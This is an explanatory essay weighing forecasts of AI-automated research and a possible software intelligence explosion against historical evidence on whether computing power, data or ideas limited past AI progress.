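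Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement too. It collected 129 moments from January to March 2026 when its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the human did badly, these figures are useful for comparing models but are little evidence of whether AI has caught up with people. In a second set of 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

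AI has done much better on problems with a clear score. In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a properly trained strong model. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) at the end of November 2026, describes a similar division of labour across the industry, with AI systems proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects while people set the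 priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Three years of progress in one

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. The forecast begins when AI supplies the 900-fold increase in research labour described in the previous section. It assumes that the supply of computing power stays fixed after that and that people do not slow down to check for safety.

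Their model repeatedly draws three main numbers at random. The first is the initial speedup in software progress, between 2 and 32 with a median of 8. The second is r, the returns to research, between 0.4 and 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The third is how much more efficient AI software could become before reaching its limits, which they put at a million to ten quadrillion times.

None of the three comes from a past delay. For the initial speedup, Davidson and Houlden compared several estimates:

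| Source of the estimate | Speedup in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers, asked for the total effect | 10 |
| The same survey, adding up separate sources of speedup | 28 |
| Researchers' guesses about working with a tenth of the computing | 21 |
| *AI 2027*'s analysis of an AI that matches top human coders | 5 |
| *AI 2027*'s analysis of a superhuman AI researcher | 417 |
| A simple economic formula | 15 |

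They also cite Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment as a reason to expect a large multiplier, without taking a number from it. Their median of 8 is lower than most of the estimates, partly because earlier, weaker AI systems will already have made the easier improvements.

The result depends mostly on the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing. With computing fixed, three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, and ten years requires twenty. Under their assumptions, the initial speedup has about a 60% chance of being at least 6 and about a 17% chance of being at least 20. The full simulation puts the chances of three and ten years of progress in one year at 57% and 18%. The feedback loop makes some simulated futures faster and others slower, but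 it hardly changes these figures, which come largely from a judgement about how much 900 times the labour would speed up software progress. Forethought based that judgement mainly on researchers' opinions, and early-invention estimates are supposed to inform the same judgement.

The estimate of r relies more on history. Epoch AI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden double this figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because computing for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger machines, and to 1.2 because progress should get harder as software nears its limits. The doubling to 2.8 rests on small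 experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 3 to 1.7 because some past algorithms may have worked only on the larger machines that had just become available, which would make past researchers look more productive than researchers with fixed hardware would be. Estimating how much earlier past algorithms could have been invented would help check this reduction. If many of them could have worked on older, smaller machines, the reduction is too large and r should be higher.

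Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their model also can't represent a new paradigm, whether one that superhuman AI discovers or one that it needs and cannot find.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model and now a more dramatic forecast. The model covers the automation of coding, then of *research taste* (skill at choosing and judging experiments), and then an intelligence explosion. It uses historical trends. To predict when AI would automate coding, the original version used METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans.

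The forecast depended heavily on how those trends would change. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the model for having 33 parameters, compared with 8 in its own. One of the 33, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to this kind of problem by adding two other ways to predict the date, one based on companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift method starts from Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to 20x. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1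 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates in the full model, but the forecasters disagreed. Their median dates for automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 at the start of the year and mid-2028 in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came out.

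The forecast changed again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

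Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. So they kept only the simulated futures that matched that figure, in which the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

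This forecast starts from a speedup that METR estimated in 2026, so it doesn't require guessing what more researchers would have done in the 2010s. It still requires an assumption about how quickly AI's research taste will improve. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong user's variant of the model, makes that assumption explicit and separates two skills: telling which small-scale results will hold up in large models, and telling whether a measured improvement is valuable at all. If both improve as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes research taste does, the variant predicts AI that can outperform top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, because it is hard to score and therefore hard to train, the date moves to February 2029. Researchers lacked something close to this second skill during the decades when belief propagation was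 in print but nobody had seen how many uses it had.

Others who accept that AI research has sped up are more cautious about what follows. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, but he is less sure that an explosion would follow, partly because the computing power available for experiments could still limit the speedup.

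Tadepalli (2026) questions the 1.7 figure itself in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for them, since otherwise they can't test all their new ideas. Once Tadepalli accounts for that extra computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

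## The case that computing power and data set the pace

Tadepalli attributes much of one company's recent acceleration to extra computing. Sceptics of a large speedup make a similar argument about the whole history of AI. They say people had many of the essential ideas decades early, and progress came when machines became cheap enough to put them into practice. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the fullest version of this case, arguing that hardware efficiency (how much computing a dollar buys) was the main constraint on AI for about seventy years.

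### Early ideas and small machines

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that simple statistics of English text could predict the next symbol from the ones before it. The same paper introduced entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next symbol remains, and developers still score language models with a measure derived from it. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and adjusts the weights when its answer is wrong. By 1962 he was discussing networks with many layers. The usual way to train such networks is backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Several people found early versions of backpropagation before AI researchers widely adopted it in the mid-1980s.

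These ideas took much longer to put to use. In 1988 IBM created Candide, a translation program that learned from the records of the Canadian parliament, which were just large enough for the kind of word-counting Shannon had described. In 1990, more than forty years after Shannon's paper, Jeffrey Elman proposed using recurrent networks to predict the next word.

As evidence from the time, MIT FutureTech cites *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (1990), in which Widrow and Lehr wrote that most researchers simulated neural networks on ordinary computers, whose limited speed kept the networks small. MIT FutureTech leaves out the rest of the sentence, which says that even small networks had tackled some surprisingly difficult problems. Networks with fewer than 150 artificial neurons had generated speech and detected undersea mines.

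Widrow and Lehr also describe a shortage of ideas. After some early successes, Widrow's laboratory at Stanford tried and failed to find a learning rule for networks with several adjustable layers, then moved to signal processing for twenty years. Paul Werbos developed such a rule, backpropagation, in 1971 and published it in a 1974 dissertation that almost nobody in the field knew about. David Parker rediscovered it in 1982, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams rediscovered it again a few years later. Widrow and Lehr credit its eventual success mostly to how clearly Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained it.

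So the field was short of both. If researchers had been better read, networks like the mine detectors might have appeared ten years sooner, because they were small enough for modest machines. There is no evidence in this history that a useful chatbot would also have appeared ten years sooner.

### How bigger computers lead to new ideas

Old ideas show only that some ideas came early. MIT FutureTech also makes the stronger claim that algorithms and data are "downstream of compute". If so, faster computers would have given researchers a reason to design methods that exploit raw computing power, besides revealing good ideas and attracting people to work on them.

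Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, they gave several kinds of evidence that ideas follow compute:

- Traditional software has improved by roughly 30% a year, about as fast as hardware. AI software did the same until deep learning took off, and then it accelerated at the same time as the growth in computing.
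- New algorithms and designs tend to come from companies with many GPUs, and less often from universities.
- Many of the big advances were about using hardware well. The Transformer exploits chips that do many calculations at once. FlashAttention is a faster way of computing attention on those chips, and the Chinchilla scaling law tells developers how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data.

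Erdil added that researchers ten or fifteen years earlier probably would not even have known which kinds of innovation to look for, because they lacked what people later learned from using far more computing power.

This argument changes the first step in converting a delay into a speedup, which is choosing the date when an advance became feasible. A computer from 2010 could have run a small Transformer. But if the reasons to look for such a design came from experiments on the parallel chips of the following years, the right starting date might be 2015. The delay is then two years instead of seven, which leaves much less for extra researchers to remove.

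The evidence has other explanations, though. Companies with many GPUs also compete hardest for the best researchers, so advances would cluster there even if talent mattered more. Software and computing power could also have improved faster at the same time because investment in both surged. Patel objected that OpenAI had at first overtaken Google DeepMind with much less computing power. Erdil replied that either talent or computing power can run short, so a well-run company can beat a richer one that wastes its machines. Forecasts about automated research depend on what happens when research effort grows enormously and computing power doesn't. As Erdil said, nobody has run that experiment. Besiroglu knew of AI companies that give several teams different amounts of staff and computing power, but none had published the results.

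The stronger claim also combines two effects of bigger computers that have opposite implications for automated research. First, a large experiment can show that an idea works when a small one can't, and extra researchers can't get that result without the machine. Second, impressive results persuade people to join the field. If faster computers helped mainly by attracting people, then the field was short of researchers, and a company with automated researchers can add more without needing impressive results to recruit them. MIT FutureTech doesn't estimate how much of the effect came from each.

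### What Claude Opus would have cost in 1946 and 2012

Training a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. MIT FutureTech's most striking evidence is how much that computing would have cost in the past, assuming the necessary algorithms and data were already available.

For 1946, the calculation uses ENIAC, the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer, which did about 500 operations a second. It cost $487,000 to build and ran for nine years. Electricity at full power adds about $240,000, for a total of roughly $12 million in 2026 dollars. In nine years of non-stop work, one ENIAC would have done about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so reaching 10²⁶ would have taken about 700 trillion ENIACs.

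The same method gives a price for computing on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, which cost $97 million and had a working life of seven years. MIT FutureTech assumes Titan would have run at a quarter of its maximum speed. Its price for today is based on H100 chips rented at $1.50 an hour each and running at 40% of their maximum speed.

| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | Rented H100s, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
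| Operations a second, per machine or chip | 500 | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Time one would need for 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁵ years | 470 years | 8,000 years |
| Total cost in 2026 dollars | $9 billion trillion | $12 billion | $105 million |

The 1946 price is about 70 million times the output of today's world economy. Better ideas could not have made up that difference, so the case that hardware set the pace in the early decades is overwhelming.

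MIT FutureTech makes an arithmetic error in comparing the periods. It puts the fall in cost from 1946 to 2012 at 719 trillion-fold, but $9 billion trillion divided by $12 billion is a little over 7 × 10¹¹, or about 700 billion-fold. The error also affects its calculation that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment over the same period. With the corrected figure, efficiency grew only about 1.7 times more.

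The investment figures, growth of 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since, make sense only as growth in the amount of computing used, which rises both when people spend more and when hardware gets cheaper. Fourteen years at 4.3-fold comes to about 700 million-fold, so if the figures measured money, a training run that cost $1,000 in 2012 would now cost $700 billion. Read as growth in computing, they support part of the sceptics' case and undermine another part. Cheaper hardware accounts for all the growth in computing before 2012, but for a factor of only about 114 since then. The remaining six-million-fold increase came from people deciding to spend more.

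By 2012, hardware prices no longer ruled out a model like Claude Opus. MIT FutureTech says a government or one of the largest companies could in principle have afforded it, though not easily. The $12 billion estimate spreads the cost of each machine over seven years. Finishing the job in one year would have taken 470 Titans running at once. They would have cost about $46 billion to build and drawn nearly four gigawatts of electricity, as much as several large power stations produce.

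A smaller model would have been cheap to train. At the same price per operation, the 10²¹ FLOP needed for GPT-2 would have cost about $120,000, and Titan could have done the work in under two days. OpenAI didn't release GPT-2 until 2019, but the price of a single training run doesn't explain the seven-year delay. For most of that time, there was no Transformer, no training text, and no one who expected the result to be worth having.

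The willingness to spend may itself have depended on an idea. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said companies realised around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, that adding computing and data to the same recipe would reliably produce a better model. This made training runs a low-risk investment, whereas paying researchers to find something new is a gamble. Sceptics can answer that people learned this from large training runs, so computing still came first. But if money was the obstacle, someone who worked out the pattern earlier from cheaper experiments could have brought the spending forward.

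### Inventions that appear as soon as they can

The history of technology gives the sceptics another argument. If several people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, the timing probably depended less on any one person's insight than on something they all had access to. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give examples in *The future of AI is already written*. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were the norm in science, and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation.

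Barnett and colleagues apply this to AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so missing ideas could have delayed it by only about two years.

But Nvidia's revenue depended on how many chips people wanted to buy. If more people had known in 2012 what large language models could do, they would have ordered more chips, and the starting date would have been earlier. The two-year delay therefore leaves out any time when people didn't yet know the chips were worth buying.

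Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries and inventions are also weak evidence of how common they are. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 150 cases in 1922 and that Merton counted 261 in 1961, but neither number is a rate. The economist Matt Clancy has reviewed attempts to measure the rate and tentatively estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous. He puts the chance that someone else will reinvent a given invention within ten years at perhaps 8%.

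If 8% is right, most inventions would have come much later without the person who made them, and extra inventors would make a large difference. Suppose ten times as many people worked on the same problems, each as likely to succeed as the people working on them now. The chance that someone would find a given invention within ten years would rise from 8% to about 57%.

The sceptics have a good reply for major advances. Clancy writes in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas we know will be big and much less common for the rest. An idea as valuable as the Transformer might have attracted several inventors at about the same time. But Favaro and Clark believe that most progress comes from the thousands of smaller improvements between breakthroughs, and these are closer to the ordinary inventions that nobody else was about to make. The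 argument from simultaneous discovery is therefore weakest for these smaller improvements, which are the kind of work AI systems already do best.

Evidence that doesn't rely on coincidences also supports Barnett and colleagues' conclusion. In 2026 the writer Brian Potter asked Claude when each of 166 inventions could first have been made. According to extracts on (Roughly) Daily, three quarters of those made after 1900 came within ten years of when Claude estimated they had become straightforward to make. The usual obstacle was missing technology, and missing scientific theory was much less common. The jet engine, for example, first needed better compressors and steels that could survive high temperatures.

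Ten years is a short delay in the history of technology, but it is longer than the seven-year delay in the Transformer example. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes the Wright brothers as only just behind the earliest feasible date for powered flight. It places that date in the late 1880s, about fifteen years before they flew. If AI advances typically come ten or fifteen years after they become feasible, a great many feasible ones have not been made yet. The claim that an invention came "soon after it became possible" therefore supports a low forecast for AI only if "soon" means within a year or two.

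### From this history to a low forecast

MIT FutureTech uses its history to forecast that spending on training will hit a limit, because a simple extrapolation has that spending exceeding the output of the world economy by 2040. Unless revenue from AI soon pays for its expansion, progress would then depend much more on slow improvements in hardware. The forecast is not about automated researchers.

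Other authors apply the argument to automated research, but none writes out the whole calculation, so this is a reconstruction. Barnett and colleagues say GPT-4 arrived about two years after computing made it possible. If the same is true of other advances, automated researchers could remove at most a two-year delay. If computing kept growing, ten years would then bring twelve years' worth of progress, a speedup of 1.2. If computing stopped growing, as in a software intelligence explosion, the field would gain two years of progress and then stall. This is the earlier example in which hardware makes each advance feasible, but with a backlog of two years instead of seven.

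Progress stalls because researchers run short of informative experiments. If a thousand times as many researchers share the same chips, each has a thousandth of the computing power. They can plan their tests more carefully and waste fewer of them, but they can't all test their ideas in large models. Eventually they have run the experiments that can separate good ideas from bad on the available machines, and the remaining ideas look equally good on paper. In an extreme version of this argument, Erdil told Patel that people trying to make AI systems reliably safe with 2016's computing power would have discovered none of the things that later proved useful, and that a twenty-year pause at a fixed level of computing power would not achieve much either.

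Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the argument more cautiously. It says a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but argues that research also needs data from experiments. Of the kinds of software it compares, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. On this view, progress accelerates until computing power runs short and more chips have to be built. AI could help build them only if it had spread through the semiconductor industry and its suppliers. The paper adds that programmers have been automating parts of their own work for decades, with shared code libraries and more recently with AI, without causing an explosion in research.

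They also admit that all this evidence is of low quality. How long the acceleration would last depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, and they knew of no good estimate of that. The code library example shows only that partial automation hasn't caused an explosion. Most people who expect an explosion would predict that too, because in their forecasts the large speedup comes when AI can do nearly all of the work.

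Sutskever's figures count against the strongest form of the argument. He said that AlexNet used two GPUs, and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's. He thinks it is far from obvious that research needs as much computing power as possible, although building the best product does. If discoveries can still be made with so few chips, a company with hundreds of thousands could look for many at once. Convincing other people might still take larger tests, as it did with the Transformer.

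Patel also pointed out that better software lets researchers run experiments with less computing power, as it does for AutomatedCorp. This helps most when they repeat a test of fixed size, such as training a model as good as GPT-4, and less if they have to test each new idea in the largest model anyone can train.

### Data as a separate limit

Training also needs data, which, like computing power, can't easily be replaced by thinking. MIT FutureTech treats data mostly as a consequence of hardware. Even scanning printed books accurately, for example, needs software that is itself a form of AI. But MIT FutureTech's price for 1946 leaves out the text, and it acknowledges that paying people to write as much as the internet contains would have been extremely expensive. After computers became cheap, people took years to fill the internet with writing.

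Sceptics make the same argument about data as about computing power. Past models improved as the amount of training data grew exponentially. That growth can't continue, let alone speed up, so extra researchers would have little to train better models on.

Forethought replied in 2026 that this argument is wrong about what people are extrapolating. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, so a forecast based on past progress doesn't assume the amount of data keeps growing. Experiments don't use up data either, since researchers can train a thousand test models on the same text. And an AI that is excellent at research could look for training methods that let models learn from as few examples as a person does.

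The second point is sound, but the first depends partly on how software progress is defined. The usual measure counts only the computing required, which can fall even if models need just as much data, or better data. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much less data language models need than they used to, and that much of the measured progress may have come from improving the data. Companies have done this by filtering text, paying experts to record how they work, and building practice tasks out of real software.

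All of these methods draw on skills that people already have. Once AI is better than the best human experts, it has nobody to copy and must produce better examples itself. Forethought thinks AI can do this, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but expects it to be slower than learning from people. Forethought expects a second slowdown when AI invents new techniques. Current models understand Transformers because people wrote millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them, and no such material would exist for a method that an AI had just discovered.

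Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each slows every step by about the same proportion. If AI would otherwise have taken four months to make one large advance and one month to make the next, the first might take six months and the second six weeks, so the second would still be much faster. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. The argument assumes that the proportion stays the same. If answers become harder to check as problems move further beyond human ability, later steps would be slowed more than earlier ones.

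Software advances that depend on growing training compute are a related problem, which Forethought thinks could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. If progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, the returns to research, r, would also be half as large. Forethought classes this as a limit on computing because it would arise no matter how much data there was. Davidson and Houlden's model already reduces r by nearly that much, from 3 to 1.7, and its final value of 1.2 leaves little room for a larger reduction.

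## Would the ideas have worked on the computers of their day?

Advances that help only in large models are hard to recognise on small computers. If most important advances are like this, past ones were delayed largely by hardware, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find the next ones. If the ideas would have worked well enough on the computers of their day for people to notice, the delays are better evidence that too little thought went into finding them.

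### A 1989 network with the methods of 2022

The closest thing to a direct test of whether later ideas would have worked earlier is *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits from zip codes. Yann LeCun and colleagues built the original, which Karpathy believes was the first real-world use of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation. He wanted to see how much better it could have been with 33 years of later ideas.

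The original network had 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on 7,291 small images, using a Sun workstation. Karpathy trained his copy on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank similar ones from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern methods one after another.

| Version of the network | Test digits misread |
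|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| with a modern way of scoring errors during training | 87 |
| and a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| and training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| and dropout (switching off random neurons during training), with simpler neurons | 32 |

Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors. They nearly quadrupled the training time, so the 1989 workstation would have needed almost twelve days, which LeCun's group could presumably have spared. The most useful change, shifting the images slightly, takes no theory and little code, so the field was held back in 1989 at least partly by a lack of ideas.

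Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. A tiny Transformer for images did worse than LeCun's network, which had about as many parameters. Several other famous inventions of the following decades matter mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer. More data would have helped too. With about seven times as many training images, the unmodified network made 54 errors and the modernised one made 24.

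The experiment also leaves out the search for methods that work. Karpathy knew which methods had proved successful over the previous 33 years, while a researcher in 1989 would also have had to try the ones that failed. Each trial would have taken several days.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that researchers could by then match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, with 44 times less computing. They assumed the price of computing halves every two years, and at that rate a 44-fold saving equals about eleven years of falling prices. So someone with the methods of 2019 might have matched AlexNet in about 2001 for the same money. But they would have lacked the training images, because ImageNet, the collection AlexNet learned from, dates from 2009.

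That estimate also assumes that researchers could have found the more efficient version first. Hernandez and Brown suggest that some AI research goes through two stages, in which researchers first achieve a new ability using a great deal of computing and then reduce the amount it needs. If researchers needed the first stage to know what to refine, AlexNet's level of accuracy was out of reach in 2001, even though the computers were fast enough.

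### Gains in small models and large ones

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which Josephson co-wrote and described in Epoch AI's newsletter, tried to sort advances by whether they need scale. It calls an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. The researchers first classified well-known techniques from published work, partly by checking whether developers used them in small models or only in the largest ones.

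They then tested five of the techniques on scaled-down copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each copy for 50,000 steps. Their measure, *compute-equivalent gain*, is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final accuracy, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same accuracy. A gain of 2 means the modified model needed half the computing, and a gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

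| Technique | Authors' class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm (keeps the signals inside the network in a steady range) | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE (encodes how far apart words are) | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when generating text) | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
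| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some of the others) | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Josephson's essay gives the combined gain as about 3.5, which is the result for the smaller model. The gain in the larger model was 1.8, so the supposedly compute-independent techniques lost about half their combined benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. The two compute-dependent techniques did better in the larger model, but neither was an improvement even there. Results from two sizes this close together are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Training efficiency is also the wrong test for multi-query attention, whose main purpose is to speed up a finished model. In the original 2019 tests, it made the part of the model that generates text about twelve times faster.

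The much larger gains in the study come from other papers. Sanderson and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a gain of 7 to 11 and the Transformer with 20 to 50. Josephson gives a range of 10 to 50 or more for the biggest compute-dependent advances, and guesses that they account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far. He concludes that researchers needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate these advances, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder.

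### A discovery run on a 2007 graphics card

A commenter on Josephson's essay called that conclusion false. The papers that introduced the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention reported training runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten million times less than today's largest runs. The commenter thought the inventors had probably found the ideas with 5 to 100 times less compute than the papers reported. Researchers can discover an improvement using small models even if it helps large models more, so long as they can tell from small experiments that it will help the large ones.

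The origin of the Transformer's 20-to-50-fold gain supports the commenter. Sanderson and colleagues took the figure from *Attention Is All You Need*, where the smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or twelve hours on eight GPUs, and the larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹. So the gain credited to the Transformer "at scale" appeared in its inventors' small runs. The figure somewhat overstates the gain, because it compares the Transformers with ensembles, which combine several models and need much more computing. The Transformers used five or six times less computing than the best single models and translated better.

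Sanderson and colleagues accept that people may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments. The question is then how early such an experiment was possible.

Suppose discovering the Transformer took a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is within the commenter's range. The training times in the 2017 paper imply that each GPU did about 9.5 trillion operations a second. If graphics cards doubled in speed every two years, the run would have taken roughly the following times on earlier cards.

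| Year of the card | One run on one card | A hundred runs on eight cards |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29 hours | 15 days |
| 2012 | 7 days | 12 weeks |
| 2007 | 39 days | 16 months |

The figures for 2012 and 2007 are extrapolations, and they ignore the smaller memory of older cards and the work of writing software for them. Even so, a single run would have been practical in 2007. Finding a good design takes many runs, though, and the 2017 paper credits one of its authors with testing "countless model variants". A group with eight cards could have done a hundred runs in a little over a year.

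The same calculation rules out much earlier dates. LeCun's digit reader took roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to train. At the speed of his workstation, a training run of 10¹⁸ FLOP would have taken more than 100,000 years.

### Would anyone have noticed?

A run that finishes is useful only if the result looks better than what people already have. Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence on this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each design:

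error above the unavoidable minimum = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing used in training, A is a constant, and α describes how quickly the error falls as computing grows. They found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.093 for a modern Transformer, and 0.089 for a Transformer built mostly from parts available in 2017. These small differences compound, so each time the LSTM gets ten times more computing, the modern Transformer's advantage in computing efficiency nearly doubles.

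The fitted curves imply that a 2017-style Transformer would need only about a twentieth of the computing to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training that LSTM would have taken 39 days on a 2007 card, while a Transformer could have reached the same accuracy in about two days. So although the Transformer was a compute-dependent advance, its advantage would have been obvious even on hardware from ten years before its invention.

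This strengthens the case that a shortage of ideas caused a long delay, at least for the Transformer. But people in 2007 may not have had a reason to look for such a design, so Erdil's argument about learning from bigger computers still applies. The estimate also assumes the imaginary researcher had a great deal of text from the web and several other techniques from after 2007, including the method for adjusting the weights.

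The Transformer is probably an unusually favourable example. As the commenter pointed out, the advances Josephson discusses are famous because each was a single large improvement, which is the easiest kind to spot in small experiments. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a 1.5-fold gain. A researcher can see a twentyfold saving in one run, but might need many careful runs to tell a 1.1-fold gain from luck, and would miss it if it appeared only in large models. The commenter thought it quite plausible that the techniques AI companies now keep secret are harder to predict from small tests.

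The historical record also leaves out ideas that researchers dropped after disappointing results in small models. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but large ones better. Nobody knows how many such algorithms researchers have dropped. A list of successful inventions therefore makes small experiments look more reliable than they are.

Researchers can train a new design at several small sizes and extend the trend, rather than rely on a single small result. A commenter noted that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Another asked whether the method had worked as well for GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing. Predicting how one chosen design will scale is also easier than choosing among hundreds of new ones.

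Josephson reports a similar argument from Davidson, who noted that software progress had not slowed even as fewer of the world's experiments came close to the size of the largest models. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent advances. If he is right, automated researchers at such a company could find them too, as long as they had enough chips for all the mid-sized tests they wanted to run.

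### Progress that depended on growing computers

Another commenter on Josephson's essay pointed out that even if small experiments can find every advance, gains that grow with scale would shrink once computing power stopped growing. The larger the share of past gains that came from scale, the more software progress would slow.

Suppose researchers had no new ideas after inventing the Transformer, but trained larger Transformers each year. Someone who compared each year's model with an LSTM would find that the Transformer's advantage kept growing, and might record this as steady progress in algorithms. In one example, Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models then improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against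 ordinary Transformers.

Their reconstruction of the years from 2012 to 2023 gives a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency at 2023 levels of compute. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers (352-fold) and the Chinchilla rule for dividing training compute between model size and data (3.7-fold) account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the decade might come to about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

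These totals are uncertain. The experiments were far smaller than the models of 2023, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also published little about how best to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Still, the two changes account for most of the progress in all these versions.

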